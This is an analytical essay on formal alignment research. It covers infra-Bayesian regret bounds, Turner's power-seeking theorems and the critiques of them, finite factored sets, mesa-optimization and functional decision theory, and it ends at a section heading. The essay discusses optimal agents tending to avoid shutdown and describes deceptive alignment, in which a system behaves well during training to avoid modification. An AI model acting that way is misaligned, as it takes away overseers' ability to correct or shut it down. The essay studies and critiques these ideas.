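A bandit has no memory, since each round starts afresh. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved bounds for a much wider class of problems, including some in which one action affects what the agent can do next. The paper appeared at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), one of the main venues for this kind of mathematics. Its result for what theorists call robust Markov decision processes makes these assumptions:

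1. The learner plays *T* episodes of *H* steps each, and every episode begins in the same state. There are *S* states and *A* actions, both finite numbers. The learner sees which state it is in and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.
2. For each step, state and action there is a closed convex set of distributions over the reward and the next state. The learner doesn't know these sets. Nature may pick any member, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.
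3. Nature has at least one permitted way of behaving under which the expected reward from any point to the end of the episode is never more than 1.

There is then an algorithm whose regret, in every such environment, is at most

Õ(*H*√(*S*³*AT*))

where Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The comparison is with the best reward per episode that a policy could guarantee if it knew the sets.

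For episodes of ten steps, with five states and four actions, the bound is about 224√*T*, ignoring the hidden factors. Since the guaranteed reward is at most 1 per episode, the bound is uninformative until about 50,000 episodes have passed. After five million, the learner is within 0.1 of the guaranteed reward per episode. The best earlier bound for this kind of problem, from other researchers' work on games between several learners, grew with *T* to the power ⅔. At a million episodes, that factor is 10,000, while √*T* is 1,000.

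The algorithm has two parts. The first forecasts outcomes by running an imaginary prediction market, an idea that comes partly from logical induction. Appel and Kosoy cite Garrabrant and colleagues, among others, for it. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts keep contradicting it. An extra bettor, the pessimist, profits if the forecast reward is higher than the actual reward. The algorithm sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. A bettor who kept profiting would eventually hold more than that total, which is impossible, so the forecasts can't stay wrong or overoptimistic for long. The second part, which extends work by mainstream learning theorists, chooses actions that either earn a good reward or reveal which hypotheses are false.

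Kosoy's other two obstacles remain. The theorem assumes that everything starts again after each episode, so a trap can do no harm beyond the episode it occurs in, but a real agent can't count on such a reset. In the password game, the factor *S*³ makes the bound too weak to be useful. If each attempt at the 20-digit password is an episode, the bound guarantees nothing until after more than 10²⁰ episodes, although trying every password takes only about a million.

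The theorem also doesn't bound running time. Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match its regret. Kosoy and Pathak took up this question in October 2026 for a simpler problem, a bandit in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the chosen arm to the average outcome. When the possible arms form one ball and the possible outcomes form another, they found a learner with regret of about √*T* and polynomial running time. The learner tracks the region in which average outcomes have fallen so far and enlarges it after an unexpected result, so it doesn't need to identify the true hypothesis or learn about things that could happen but don't.

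Small changes to this problem make it NP-hard, so it has no fast algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, which generalizes the triangle and tetrahedron to any dimension. This is a serious restriction, because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. Planning is hard in this case, since even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis can't quickly work out which arm is best. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

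They disclose that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved their regret bound from *T* to the power ⅔ to √*T*, and that AI systems drafted the appendix proofs over many rounds of feedback. This use of AI gives readers more reason to check the theorem, though it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

### What the bounds are worth

By the standards of learning theory, this work has succeeded. A version of Kosoy's thesis appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, and COLT accepted a further paper of hers, on "ambiguous" online learning, in 2026. In 2023 she listed as open problems the extension of her bandit results to richer environments and the computational cost of learning in the bandit setting. Appel and Kosoy have since made progress on one, and Kosoy and Pathak on the other. But peer reviewers at such venues judge whether a theorem is correct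 and interesting, not whether it is relevant to alignment.

There is less sign that anyone else needs the results. Kosoy and Pathak name nobody outside the programme who applies the infra-Bayesian bounds. The nearest outside work they mention is a 2026 paper by Alireza Pour, Farnam Mansouri and Shai Ben-David, who arrived at a similar idea in which each hypothesis gives a set of acceptable answers and the learner has to guess any one of them. The clearest case of outside interest is Pathak, who went from raising doubts in online comments to working on the theory.

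Infra-Bayesian agents assume the worst only within a hypothesis, and they learn which hypotheses hold. They are therefore less timid than worst-case reasoning might suggest. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, some more informative than others. A learner with low regret on all the true ones must earn about as much as the best guarantee any of them provides. For example, if the traffic algorithm's hypotheses include "everyone goes to the beach" and it is true, the algorithm has to take advantage of it. The remaining worry is the list of hypotheses, because an agent whose true hypotheses are all vague can satisfy the regret bound while achieving very little.

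Pathak had expected the definition to use sets of distributions differently. He suggested keeping ordinary regret, which compares the learner with the best policy for the actual environment, and using the set only to express uncertainty about which environment that is. This gives the usual worst-case regret if the set contains every distribution, and the average regret that a Bayesian would use if it contains just one. His version would count the 25 minutes wasted at the lights. But stricter comparisons can be impossible to satisfy. Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that, in some robust decision processes, regret measured against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Comparing the learner with a guaranteed reward avoids that result.

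Pathak also asked, about a different framework for proving guarantees from a model of the world, how useful a guarantee is if the world departs from the model. That question applies here too. Infra-Bayesianism makes such a departure less likely, since an incomplete description is easier to get right than a complete one, but at least one hypothesis on the list still has to be true. Researchers can also be tempted to choose assumptions because they make proofs possible. Kosoy says the only motivation for one assumption in her thesis, that the constraints on average outcomes are equations and not inequalities, is that it makes a bound much easier to derive.

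Kosoy's own test of a theory looks for richness, links with other knowledge, explanatory power and practical use. Infra-Bayesian learning does best on links. It contains the standard theory of linear bandits as a special case, shares its mathematics with two-player games, and draws on economists' work on decisions under ambiguity. It has also been rich enough to keep producing new problems. It does less well on explanatory power, because economists had already used sets of probabilities to explain choices like those in Ellsberg's puzzle. The bounds have no demonstrated practical use, and Kosoy's traffic-light example is invented.

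An alignment guarantee is still a long way off. The bounds apply to theoretical algorithms, while the most capable AI systems are trained networks. Kosoy thinks it plausible that networks such as transformers already learn roughly as her theory requires, preferring simple hypotheses that are also quick to compute with. She has made studying deep learning a low priority, partly because many academics already work on it and partly because a breakthrough might make AI more capable. Kosoy and Pathak call their result "a small step" towards the efficient learners that alignment may require. The claim that alignment requires such learners comes largely from Kosoy's own agenda.

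Giving the agent the right reward would remain the central problem even if the agent learned efficiently and faced no traps. All these theorems assume that the agent can calculate its reward from what it observes, and they show how well it can pursue that reward. If the reward is wrong, an agent with low regret competently pursues the wrong thing. Kosoy's agenda treats this as a separate problem, because people care about things they never observe, such as how many strangers have malaria. Her proposed solution is a protocol called Physicalist Superimitation, in which an AI would work out its user's values and act on them. It was a hypothesis when she described it in 2023, and the regret bounds proved since then don't cover it.

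## Power-seeking theorems: what a correct proof says about trained systems

Unlike Kosoy's regret bounds, Alexander Turner's theorems are about agents with nothing left to learn. He asked what an agent that earned as much reward as possible would tend to do, whatever the reward was for. He and four co-authors proved that, in many environments, it would tend to keep its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. The result became part of the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic, though Turner later concluded that he had been working on the wrong problem.

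In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some things, such as survival and resources, are useful for so many different goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun replied that people who fear power-hungry machines are attributing human instincts to them. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the argument by proving a result about agents with no human instincts.

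### Three rooms and an off switch

The theorems apply to Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and its reward at each step depends on the state it is in. A reward *t* steps in the future counts for γᵗ times as much as a reward now, where γ, the discount rate, is usually a number between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a larger discounted total.

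Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they ask how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If *V*(*s*, *R*) is the most that any policy can earn from state *s* under reward function *R*, then

POWER(*s*) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)]

where E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't change. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, because totals can grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

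Suppose a robot can go left or right. If it goes left, it switches off forever. If it goes right, it reaches a junction with three rooms, and it stays forever in whichever room it enters. Let the reward for each state be a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. When the robot is off, it has no choices, so its power is the average reward of one state, which is 1/2. At the junction, it can pick the best of three rooms, and the highest of three such numbers averages 3/4. So the junction has more power than the off state.

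Now suppose the robot is so patient that it cares only about its long-run average reward. Then only its final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, say 0, 1, 2 and 3, to the four final states. In six of them the off state gets the 3, so going left is optimal. In the other 18, one of the rooms gets the 3, so going right is optimal. If all 24 count equally, the robot should go right for three quarters of them. With 99 rooms, it should go right for 99% of the possible assignments.

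The proof for larger environments relies on swapping rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes the off state best, swapping the off state's reward with that of one of the rooms makes that room best. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so the assignments that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour staying on. In the theorem, "most" means that for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements make it optimal to end up somewhere else as to stay forever in any one given state. The reverse isn't guaranteed when there are three or more states where the agent can stop. A robot that has switched off can't go anywhere else, so if it is optimal for a patient robot to end up elsewhere, it must never switch off.

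A robot that cared only about the next step would have no general tendency to go right. It would compare the off state with the junction, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward.

Turner and colleagues also apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. If the player is about to meet a ghost on the left, most reward functions make it optimal to go right, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring. But the link between power and optimal behaviour isn't true by definition. The paper describes an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal twice as often, so seeking power there is usually suboptimal.

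### From a theorem to an argument about risk

Turner and colleagues published the paper in 2021 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The data science podcast TDS introduced an interview with Turner by saying that we should perhaps expect highly capable systems to seek power by default, and described his work as a more quantitative way to talk about such failures. On AXRP in September 2021, Turner used the theorem to argue that maximizing an objective is a bad starting point for designing an aligned AI.

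In the paper's discussion section, Turner and colleagues conceded that real tasks are usually only partly observable, that trained policies are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. But they also expected their main conclusions to generalize. They conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but admitted they had no formal account of when seeking power in their sense takes power away from anyone else.

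The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this missing step is most of the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doesn't dispute the proof. He points out that, by the proof's definition, an agent has more power if it is better placed to achieve its goals, which might be saving the whales or drinking green tea. The argument for catastrophe requires agents to want so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

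A defender could answer that the theorem already covers agents like Thorstad, since a reward function can include concern for other people. But such reward functions are a small minority if every rearrangement counts equally, and the theorem doesn't address whether they are also a minority among the AI systems that people actually build. Turner and colleagues partly recognised this in the original paper. They warn in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and they add in the discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward but may find it hard to avoid rewards that encourage bad behaviour.

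### Why Turner changed his mind

In March 2024 Turner wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" into proving these theorems. The essay is mainly about a different claim, that ordinary training will produce AI systems that secretly plot against their developers. In a footnote, he describes his two papers on power-seeking as "irrelevant counting arguments".

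His first reason is that a trained policy isn't an optimal policy. He argues that in the methods developers use to train large networks, the reward controls how strongly each update reinforces what the network has just done. A network trained this way may often earn a high reward, but that doesn't mean it wants reward or would do whatever earns the most. A theorem about the optimal policy for a reward function therefore doesn't tell us what policy training will find. Turner blames his mistake on the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximize their reward.

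One reply is that some learning algorithms provably converge on an optimal policy. Turner considers such proofs in *Reward is not the optimization target* and argues that if a learner were bound to end up pursuing reward, your own learning algorithm could force you to become a drug addict. Convergence proofs typically assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. A person who never tries heroin doesn't meet that condition, and neither does an AI system that never tries most of its possible actions.

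The second reason is that counting possible reward functions or networks doesn't show how likely training is to produce each one. Turner takes his main example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Suppose a network is trained to add pairs of numbers below 10,000, so that there are 19,999 possible sums. Of all the functions that fit the training examples, only one in 19,999 gives the right answer to any particular new problem, since a function can match the training data and do anything elsewhere. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would fail almost every new problem. But networks do learn to add, because gradient descent is much more likely to produce some functions than others. Researchers don't understand these biases well enough to predict from a count what a future system will do.

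The same objection applies to the robot. The figure of three quarters is correct if all 24 assignments are equally likely, but a developer who trains a robot to switch off on command isn't choosing an assignment at random. The robot might still learn to avoid the off switch, but the cause would be something in the training data, the network or the learning algorithm, none of which appears in the theorem.

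Soares worries about trained systems for much the same reason that Turner gives in his first point, so that point doesn't make alignment look easy. Turner says in the essay that he isn't arguing alignment is easy, and he excludes AI systems that developers deliberately train to be agents. When a commenter asked about training an AI for a very long time on rewards for outcomes, until it learned to pursue goals in all sorts of situations, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea.

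### Can the result be repaired?

Turner had already tried to extend the theorem beyond optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which he wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, replaces optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable from A to B if changing its settings can switch its choice from A to B. In their simplest example, a procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Changing the 1 to any other number switches the choice from A to B, so five of the six settings produce B. A procedure that always chooses A isn't retargetable.

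If B is a larger set of outcomes, such as all those in which the agent stays alive, then most settings of a suitably retargetable procedure lead to B. This holds even if the agent plans poorly or chooses partly at random, which answers the objection that real agents aren't optimal. When the paper came out, Turner thought it might apply to realistic training. But the theorem is still about how many settings lead to B, and someone who always sets the number to 1 will get A every time. By 2024 Turner was calling this paper irrelevant as well.

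In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to bring training into the theory by considering only goals consistent with what the agent learned. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that their approach replaces one idealisation with another, because they assume the agent has acquired one of these goals and then reason about the whole set.

Thorstad raises a further difficulty for any argument that counts states. He replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large group of harmless states that the robot can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three rooms, one of the nine gets the highest reward in nine cases out of twelve, so the robot should go left into Dreamland for three quarters of reward assignments. Either this is an easy solution to the problem of shutdown, or a sensible agent would see that the nine states are much the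 same and treat them as one. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, but it means that the number of states doesn't determine what the agent will do. This is a strong objection to the percentages, but a weaker one to the general idea that staying on is useful, since a working robot can do many things that differ in ways people and machines plausibly care about.

There is still a case for the theorems. Turner has suggested reading them as claims about a system's internal goals rather than about the reward used in training. If a system chooses actions for their consequences, and we know little else about its goals, it probably has some reason to preserve its options. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a similar case at greater length, finding an important truth in instrumental convergence and using a more general framework than Turner's. It suggests that such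 results are more likely to predict what AI systems do if those systems have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. It does not defend the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically dangerous.

There is little evidence from trained agents. According to *The Veto Variable*, researchers have measured power-seeking in reinforcement learning only in gridworlds, small artificial environments made of squares. Whether the most capable trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable is still an open empirical question. Turner objects to inferring the results of training from a count of reward functions. Testing that objection would require training many agents in realistic ways and recording how many preserve their options.

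Turner succeeded twice by the theorem standard, and neither his later doubts nor Thorstad's objections affect the proofs. Peer review couldn't settle whether the theorems described the right agents, and people treated the original paper as evidence about real agents despite its cautions. The terms probably made this easier. "Power" and "most" have exact meanings in the paper, but a reader who sees only the title will take "power" in its ordinary sense. Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism have a similar gap between proof and application, but a claim about prices that no trader can exploit is much harder to mistake for a forecast about AI.

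## Finite factored sets: success as a better way to frame a question

Turner's theorems gave an exact answer to a question he later thought was the wrong one. In MIRI's 2018 research statement, Nate Soares wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and admitted that MIRI couldn't yet do this for the alignment problem. Three years later his colleague Scott Garrabrant published finite factored sets, a mathematical framework for reasoning about time and cause. It includes a substantial theorem, but Garrabrant's stated aim was to become less confused about agency. His most striking claim is that researchers had overlooked an obvious question.

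### How to tell that a confusion has gone

Cantor's work on infinity is one of several historical examples in the 2018 statement. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic effects by following an intuition he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and put it into three lines of mathematics. Archimedes solved calculus problems long before anyone turned calculus into a method others could learn. In each case, one person did useful work early, but the field grew quickly only after someone made the idea easy to pass on.

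Soares sees a similar change in discussions of AI risk. He writes that in 1998 even serious thinkers said things like "the economy's already superintelligent", whereas a 14-year-old can now skip that stage by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Without an experiment, a researcher has to look for other signs that this has happened. One sign is that people can write down something they couldn't before. Logical induction excited Soares because he and his colleagues could now write down a theory of sensible probabilities for mathematical claims, when a few years earlier they couldn't write down any, and not because of a particular theorem or algorithm. Another sign is how well you can explain your own words. Soares says he would have to be careful to avoid talking nonsense if someone pressed him on what he means by "optimization", and he concludes that he is still confused about it.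 He is also encouraged when separate lines of work turn out to be connected, as when he came across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem while working on something else.

An outsider can't easily check any of this, partly because a good answer tends to sound obvious once someone has stated it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Rice and Manheim quote, expects the core of each useful idea to be about three paragraphs long, and expects reviewers to think they could have come up with it themselves. Soares complains that no AI venue publishes papers whose message is "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y". He also apologises for his own papers, which he says explained poorly what he had been confused about.

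### Who chose the variables?

Garrabrant starts from the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who showed how to infer causes from statistics. Pearl draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Different graphs imply different patterns of correlation, so the pattern in the data can sometimes show which variable came first. In MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a talk from 2021, Garrabrant calls this the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein. But it bothered him that someone has to supply the list of variables, which he thinks is "kind of cheating". The list can be wrong, as when a doctor misidentifies a symptom.

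You could try to avoid choosing variables by including every variable that anyone could define. Many of them would then be functions of one another, and Pearl's basic methods don't work in that case. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) therefore replaces Pearl's graphs with finite factored sets.

A variable on the four strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 is a question that sorts them into groups. "What is the first bit?" puts 00 and 01 in one group and 10 and 11 in the other. A factorization is a set of questions, each with at least two possible answers, such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one string. "What is the first bit?" and "What is the second bit?" form a factorization. So do "What is the first bit?" and "Do the bits differ?", because if the first bit is 1 and the bits differ, the string must be 10. The four strings have four factorizations,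 including the trivial one that consists of the question "Which string is it?" A set of six things has 61. Garrabrant was surprised to find that the standard online encyclopedia of integer sequences didn't list these counts, so he added them.

A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations. The questions in the factorization are its factors, and Garrabrant uses them to define three further ideas:

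- The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that you need to know to work out its value.
- *X* is before *Y* if the history of *Y* contains everything in the history of *X* and at least one more factor.
- *X* and *Y* are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.

Garrabrant illustrates why this deserves the name "time" with the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of squares that are each alive or dead. A square's next state depends on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours. Let the factors be the starting states of all the squares. The state of a square after one step has a history of nine starting squares, and after two steps it has a history of 25. If the 25 include the nine, the first state is before the second. If two squares are far enough apart, the histories of their states have no starting squares in common, so the states are orthogonal.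 Garrabrant compares a history to the past light cone of an event in physics, which contains everything that could have influenced the event.

His main theorem connects these definitions with statistics. Suppose each factor is set at random, independently of the others. Then two variables are orthogonal if and only if they are statistically independent for every choice of the factors' probabilities. The theorem also covers independence given the value of a third variable.

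### An order from two variables

Suppose we observe two bits, *X* and *Y*, many times and find these frequencies:

| *X* | *Y* | Probability | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | No |
| 0 | 1 | 9% | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 81% | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 9% | No |

*X* and *Y* are strongly dependent. *Y* is 1 in nine cases out of ten when *X* is 0, but in only one out of ten when *X* is 1. From these two variables alone, Pearl's method can't determine whether *X* causes *Y*, *Y* causes *X*, or something else causes both.

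Garrabrant considers a third variable, *Z*, which records whether the bits differ. They differ 90% of the time whether *X* is 0 (9 of every 10 cases) or 1 (81 of every 90), so *Z* is independent of *X*. The order follows in four steps.

1. Since *X* and *Z* are independent, treat them as orthogonal. Their histories then have no factor in common.
2. Anyone who knows *Y* and *Z* can work out *X*. So every factor in the history of *X* is also in the history of *Y* or of *Z*. Step 1 rules out *Z*, so they are all in the history of *Y*.
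3. Anyone who knows *X* and *Y* can work out *Z*, so by the same reasoning the history of *Y* contains all of the history of *Z*.
4. *Z* varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in the history of *Y* but not in the history of *X*. Therefore *X* is before *Y*.

The argument doesn't depend on what the factors are, and it still works if some of them are hidden from the observer. In the simplest process that fits, *X* first takes the value 1 with a probability of 90%, and then *Y* takes a value different from *X* with a probability of 90%, independently of what *X* is. The probability of (1, 0) is therefore 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

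Someone using Pearl's graphs could reach much the same conclusion by adding *Z* to the list of variables. But in Pearl's approach *Z* looks like an arbitrary combination of the real variables, so there is no obvious reason to add it. Garrabrant concedes that Pearl's method can infer some things that his can't, because it assumes more.

The example also bears on a question the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked in 1955: what makes "green" a better concept than an artificial one such as "grue"? In Garrabrant's version, a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. It is grue if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and bleen otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" could define our colours in terms of theirs, just as we define theirs in terms of ours, so the definitions alone don't favour either pair. But if colour and digit vary independently, with the frequencies in the table,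 then colour is before grueness, and Garrabrant takes this as part of what makes colour the more natural concept.

### A coincidence and a fair coin

You can easily write a program that chooses *Y* first and still produces the table. It sets *Y* to 1 with probability 18%. If *Y* is 1, it tosses a fair coin for *X*, and if *Y* is 0, it sets *X* to 1 with probability 81/82, or about 98.8%. For this program, the four-step argument gives the wrong order.

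A defender can reply that the program works only because someone picked its numbers to fit. If you lower the 98.8% to 95%, the bits differ 69% of the time when *X* is 0 but 90% of the time when *X* is 1, so the independence disappears. In the process that chooses *X* first, *Z* stays independent of *X* even if you change either probability. The inference therefore assumes that independence in the data is not a coincidence. Pearl's method needs a similar assumption. Garrabrant's theorem doesn't justify this assumption, because orthogonality requires independence under every setting of the probabilities, and the data come from only one setting.

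Near-coincidences are harder to dismiss. If the program replaces its fair coin with one that has a 60% chance of giving *X* = 1, the bits differ 87.8% of the time when *X* is 0 and 88.2% of the time when *X* is 1. Noticing the gap would take hundreds of thousands of observations.

The problem is worse if *X* is a fair coin and *Y* still differs from it 90% of the time. The four outcomes then have probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, which stay the same if you swap *X* and *Y*. *Z* is independent of each of them, so the argument puts *X* before *Y* and *Y* before *X*, which is impossible. No factored set can fit all the independences in this data. Garrabrant calls the case in which all four outcomes are equally likely a major obstacle. He had hoped to use probabilities from logical induction to work out which mathematical facts depend on which, and he expects this case to come up often there.

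### Whose confusion?

Garrabrant thinks the framework explains how two variables can carry information about their order, and why a list of variables is an assumption. But he most wanted to clarify agency. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) introduces the problem with a game of chess. Your next move affects who wins, my guess about that affects my move, and my move affects yours, so the causes seem to run in a circle.

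Garrabrant suggests separating the effects of a decision from the agent's model of them. If the model is a less detailed version of the effects, its history can be smaller. The model can then come before the decision, and the decision before the effects, without circularity. He also proposes a definition of observation. Roughly, an agent can act as though it has observed some fact if its choice doesn't influence whether the fact is true and wouldn't affect anything it cares about if the fact were false. He presents these ideas as speculative and says some will very likely turn out to be dead ends.

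Other people did take up the mathematics. *Finite Factored Sets*, a transcript of the talk with the audience's comments, records that Ramana Kumar was already formalising the results in HOL, a computer system for checking proofs, and that an anonymous listener asked whether the mathematics might fit reality badly. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, summarised the work in his newsletter, beginning with the idea that deep learning matters because networks learn the relevant features of their data without people designing them. In *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples*, Thomas Kehrenberg tried the framework on simple cases from Pearl's theory and warned that he might have "missed the entire point". GreaterWrong's *Finite Factored Sets*, a page of posts on the subject, lists an extension to infinitely many factors from September 2021 and two posts from early 2024 about translating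 factored sets into networks like Pearl's.

The most substantial follow-up is probably *Factored Space Models* (2024), by Garrabrant, Matthias Mayer and four others. It extends the main theorem beyond finite sets and presents the framework as a way to relate causes at different levels of detail, such as the pixels of an image and the positions of the objects in it. This has more to do with causal inference than with agents. In the introduction to his original series of posts, also called *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant promised to write more about agents that are part of their world, and he did later publish a post on counterfactuals. But in April 2026, LessWrong's reference page on finite factored sets was still a stub above a list of posts. The highest-scoring post on the list was another writer's illustrated explanation, which suggests that readers were interested in the idea but found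 the original difficult.

### A reframing that spread

Garrabrant also co-wrote a much more influential piece of deconfusion, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper gave people a vocabulary for Soares's worry that trained networks might pursue the wrong goals. Training searches for a network that scores well on some objective, which the paper calls the base objective. The resulting network may itself search for plans that score well on an objective of its own, in which case it is called a mesa-optimizer.

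The question "Will the AI do what we want?" then splits in two. Outer alignment is about whether the base objective captures what the designers want, and inner alignment is about whether the network's own objective matches the base objective. The paper also describes deceptive alignment, in which a system with a different objective behaves well during training to avoid being modified. "Inner alignment" and "deceptive alignment" are now ordinary terms in alignment research, including at AI companies.

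In a later, related experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It was still good at dodging obstacles but had learned the wrong goal.

However, this example also shows a problem with the terms. The 2019 definition requires a mesa-optimizer to search through possibilities and explicitly represent its objective, but the game-playing agent may just have learned to keep going right. Matthew Barnett made this criticism in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), arguing that a system could fail in the dangerous way without being an optimizer in the paper's sense. Turner argues that the division itself turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones, because developers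 can use reward to shape a network's behaviour without first writing down an objective that captures everything they want.

### When clarity misleads

Soares's examples most clearly suggest checking whether an idea is easy to pass on, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* passes that check easily. But people can pass on a confused idea as readily as a sound one. Eighteenth-century chemists taught each other that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, a theory that made sense of a great deal but was wrong. We can't use a feeling of clarity to distinguish such a case from Maxwell's.

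Soares's historical examples show that clear concepts are valuable, but not that researchers can recognise them by clarity alone, because each example also met some other standard. Cantor proved theorems, Maxwell's equations made predictions that physicists confirmed, and Archimedes calculated areas that anyone can check. MIRI's own experience is a reason for caution. In 2018 Soares reported that nobody in the group expected its new lines of research to die soon, but MIRI later became much more pessimistic about them. It had also decided to keep most new results private by default, partly so that researchers could think without having to justify themselves to a wide audience. Soares acknowledged that MIRI would lose useful feedback from outsiders, who are best placed to notice when an explanation makes sense only to its author.

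Turning an idea into mathematics is a better safeguard. The thought that blue is more basic than grue feels equally convincing whatever the frequencies are. Only the formal version shows that Garrabrant's explanation fails if half the symbols are blue. Finite factored sets did well by this test, since the framework was exact enough for Garrabrant to find and report a serious fault in it.

A formal theory can still be irrelevant to alignment, and two of the objections that Rice and Manheim collect are about this. Richard Ngo points out that machine learning safety research also clears up confusions, so abstract work on agents may not be the best way to do it. Shah argues that if the abstract work ends in an imprecise theory, that theory will be too many steps from a safe system to help. Abram Demski defends the abstract work, though he doesn't believe there is a "true rationality" to be found.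 He thinks safety work looks fairly hopeless while researchers are so confused about the things that words like "agency" describe.

Researchers could test such claims by writing down a confusion in advance and later checking whether a new framework resolves it. Soares's puzzle about the hunter-gatherer's forest spirits and the chess program would suit this test. Garrabrant's idea that an agent's model is a less detailed version of the world is closely related to the puzzle. But a forest full of spirits isn't a less detailed version of the forest, so Soares's question remains open.

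## Functional decision theory: the judgement of academic philosophers

In 2017, a year before MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private, two of its researchers presented functional decision theory (FDT) to outside experts. FDT is a proposed rule for choosing when something else can predict your choice. Philosophers have argued about such choices since 1969, so there was already an academic field that could judge the proposal. The best-known responses from philosophers are hostile, although a leading journal has published a defence.

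### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed what you will do, and she put the million in box B only if she expected you to take only that box.

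| Your choice | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news. If you learned that you had taken only box B, you would be 99% sure that it was full, so one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you learned that you had taken both, you would expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. For a predictor with accuracy *p*, the two choices are equally good when

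*p* × 1,000,000 = 1,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000

which gives *p* = 50.05%. By this calculation you should take one box even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best effects. Nothing you do now can change what is in box B. If the probability that it is full is *q*, then taking only box B is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves box B empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

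A causal decision theorist accepts that one-boxers tend to get richer but replies that the predictor is rewarding irrational people. Evidential and causal decision theorists both want to maximize expected value but disagree about which probabilities to use. EDT uses the probability that the box is full given your choice, while CDT uses the probability that it is full whatever you choose.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use a blackmail case to argue that EDT also goes wrong. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and may send you a letter asking for $1,000. She sends it only if you have no termites and will pay, or if you have termites and won't pay. Once you have the letter, paying would be good news, because it would mean that you have no termites, so an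 EDT agent pays.

But paying doesn't affect whether a house has termites. Suppose 1% of houses have them. People who would refuse to pay lose $10,000 on average. People who would pay lose $10,990, because they get termites just as often and also pay $1,000 whenever they don't have them. A CDT agent refuses, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is right. They want a single rule under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and also refuses to pay when the letter arrives.

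### The rule and the gap in it

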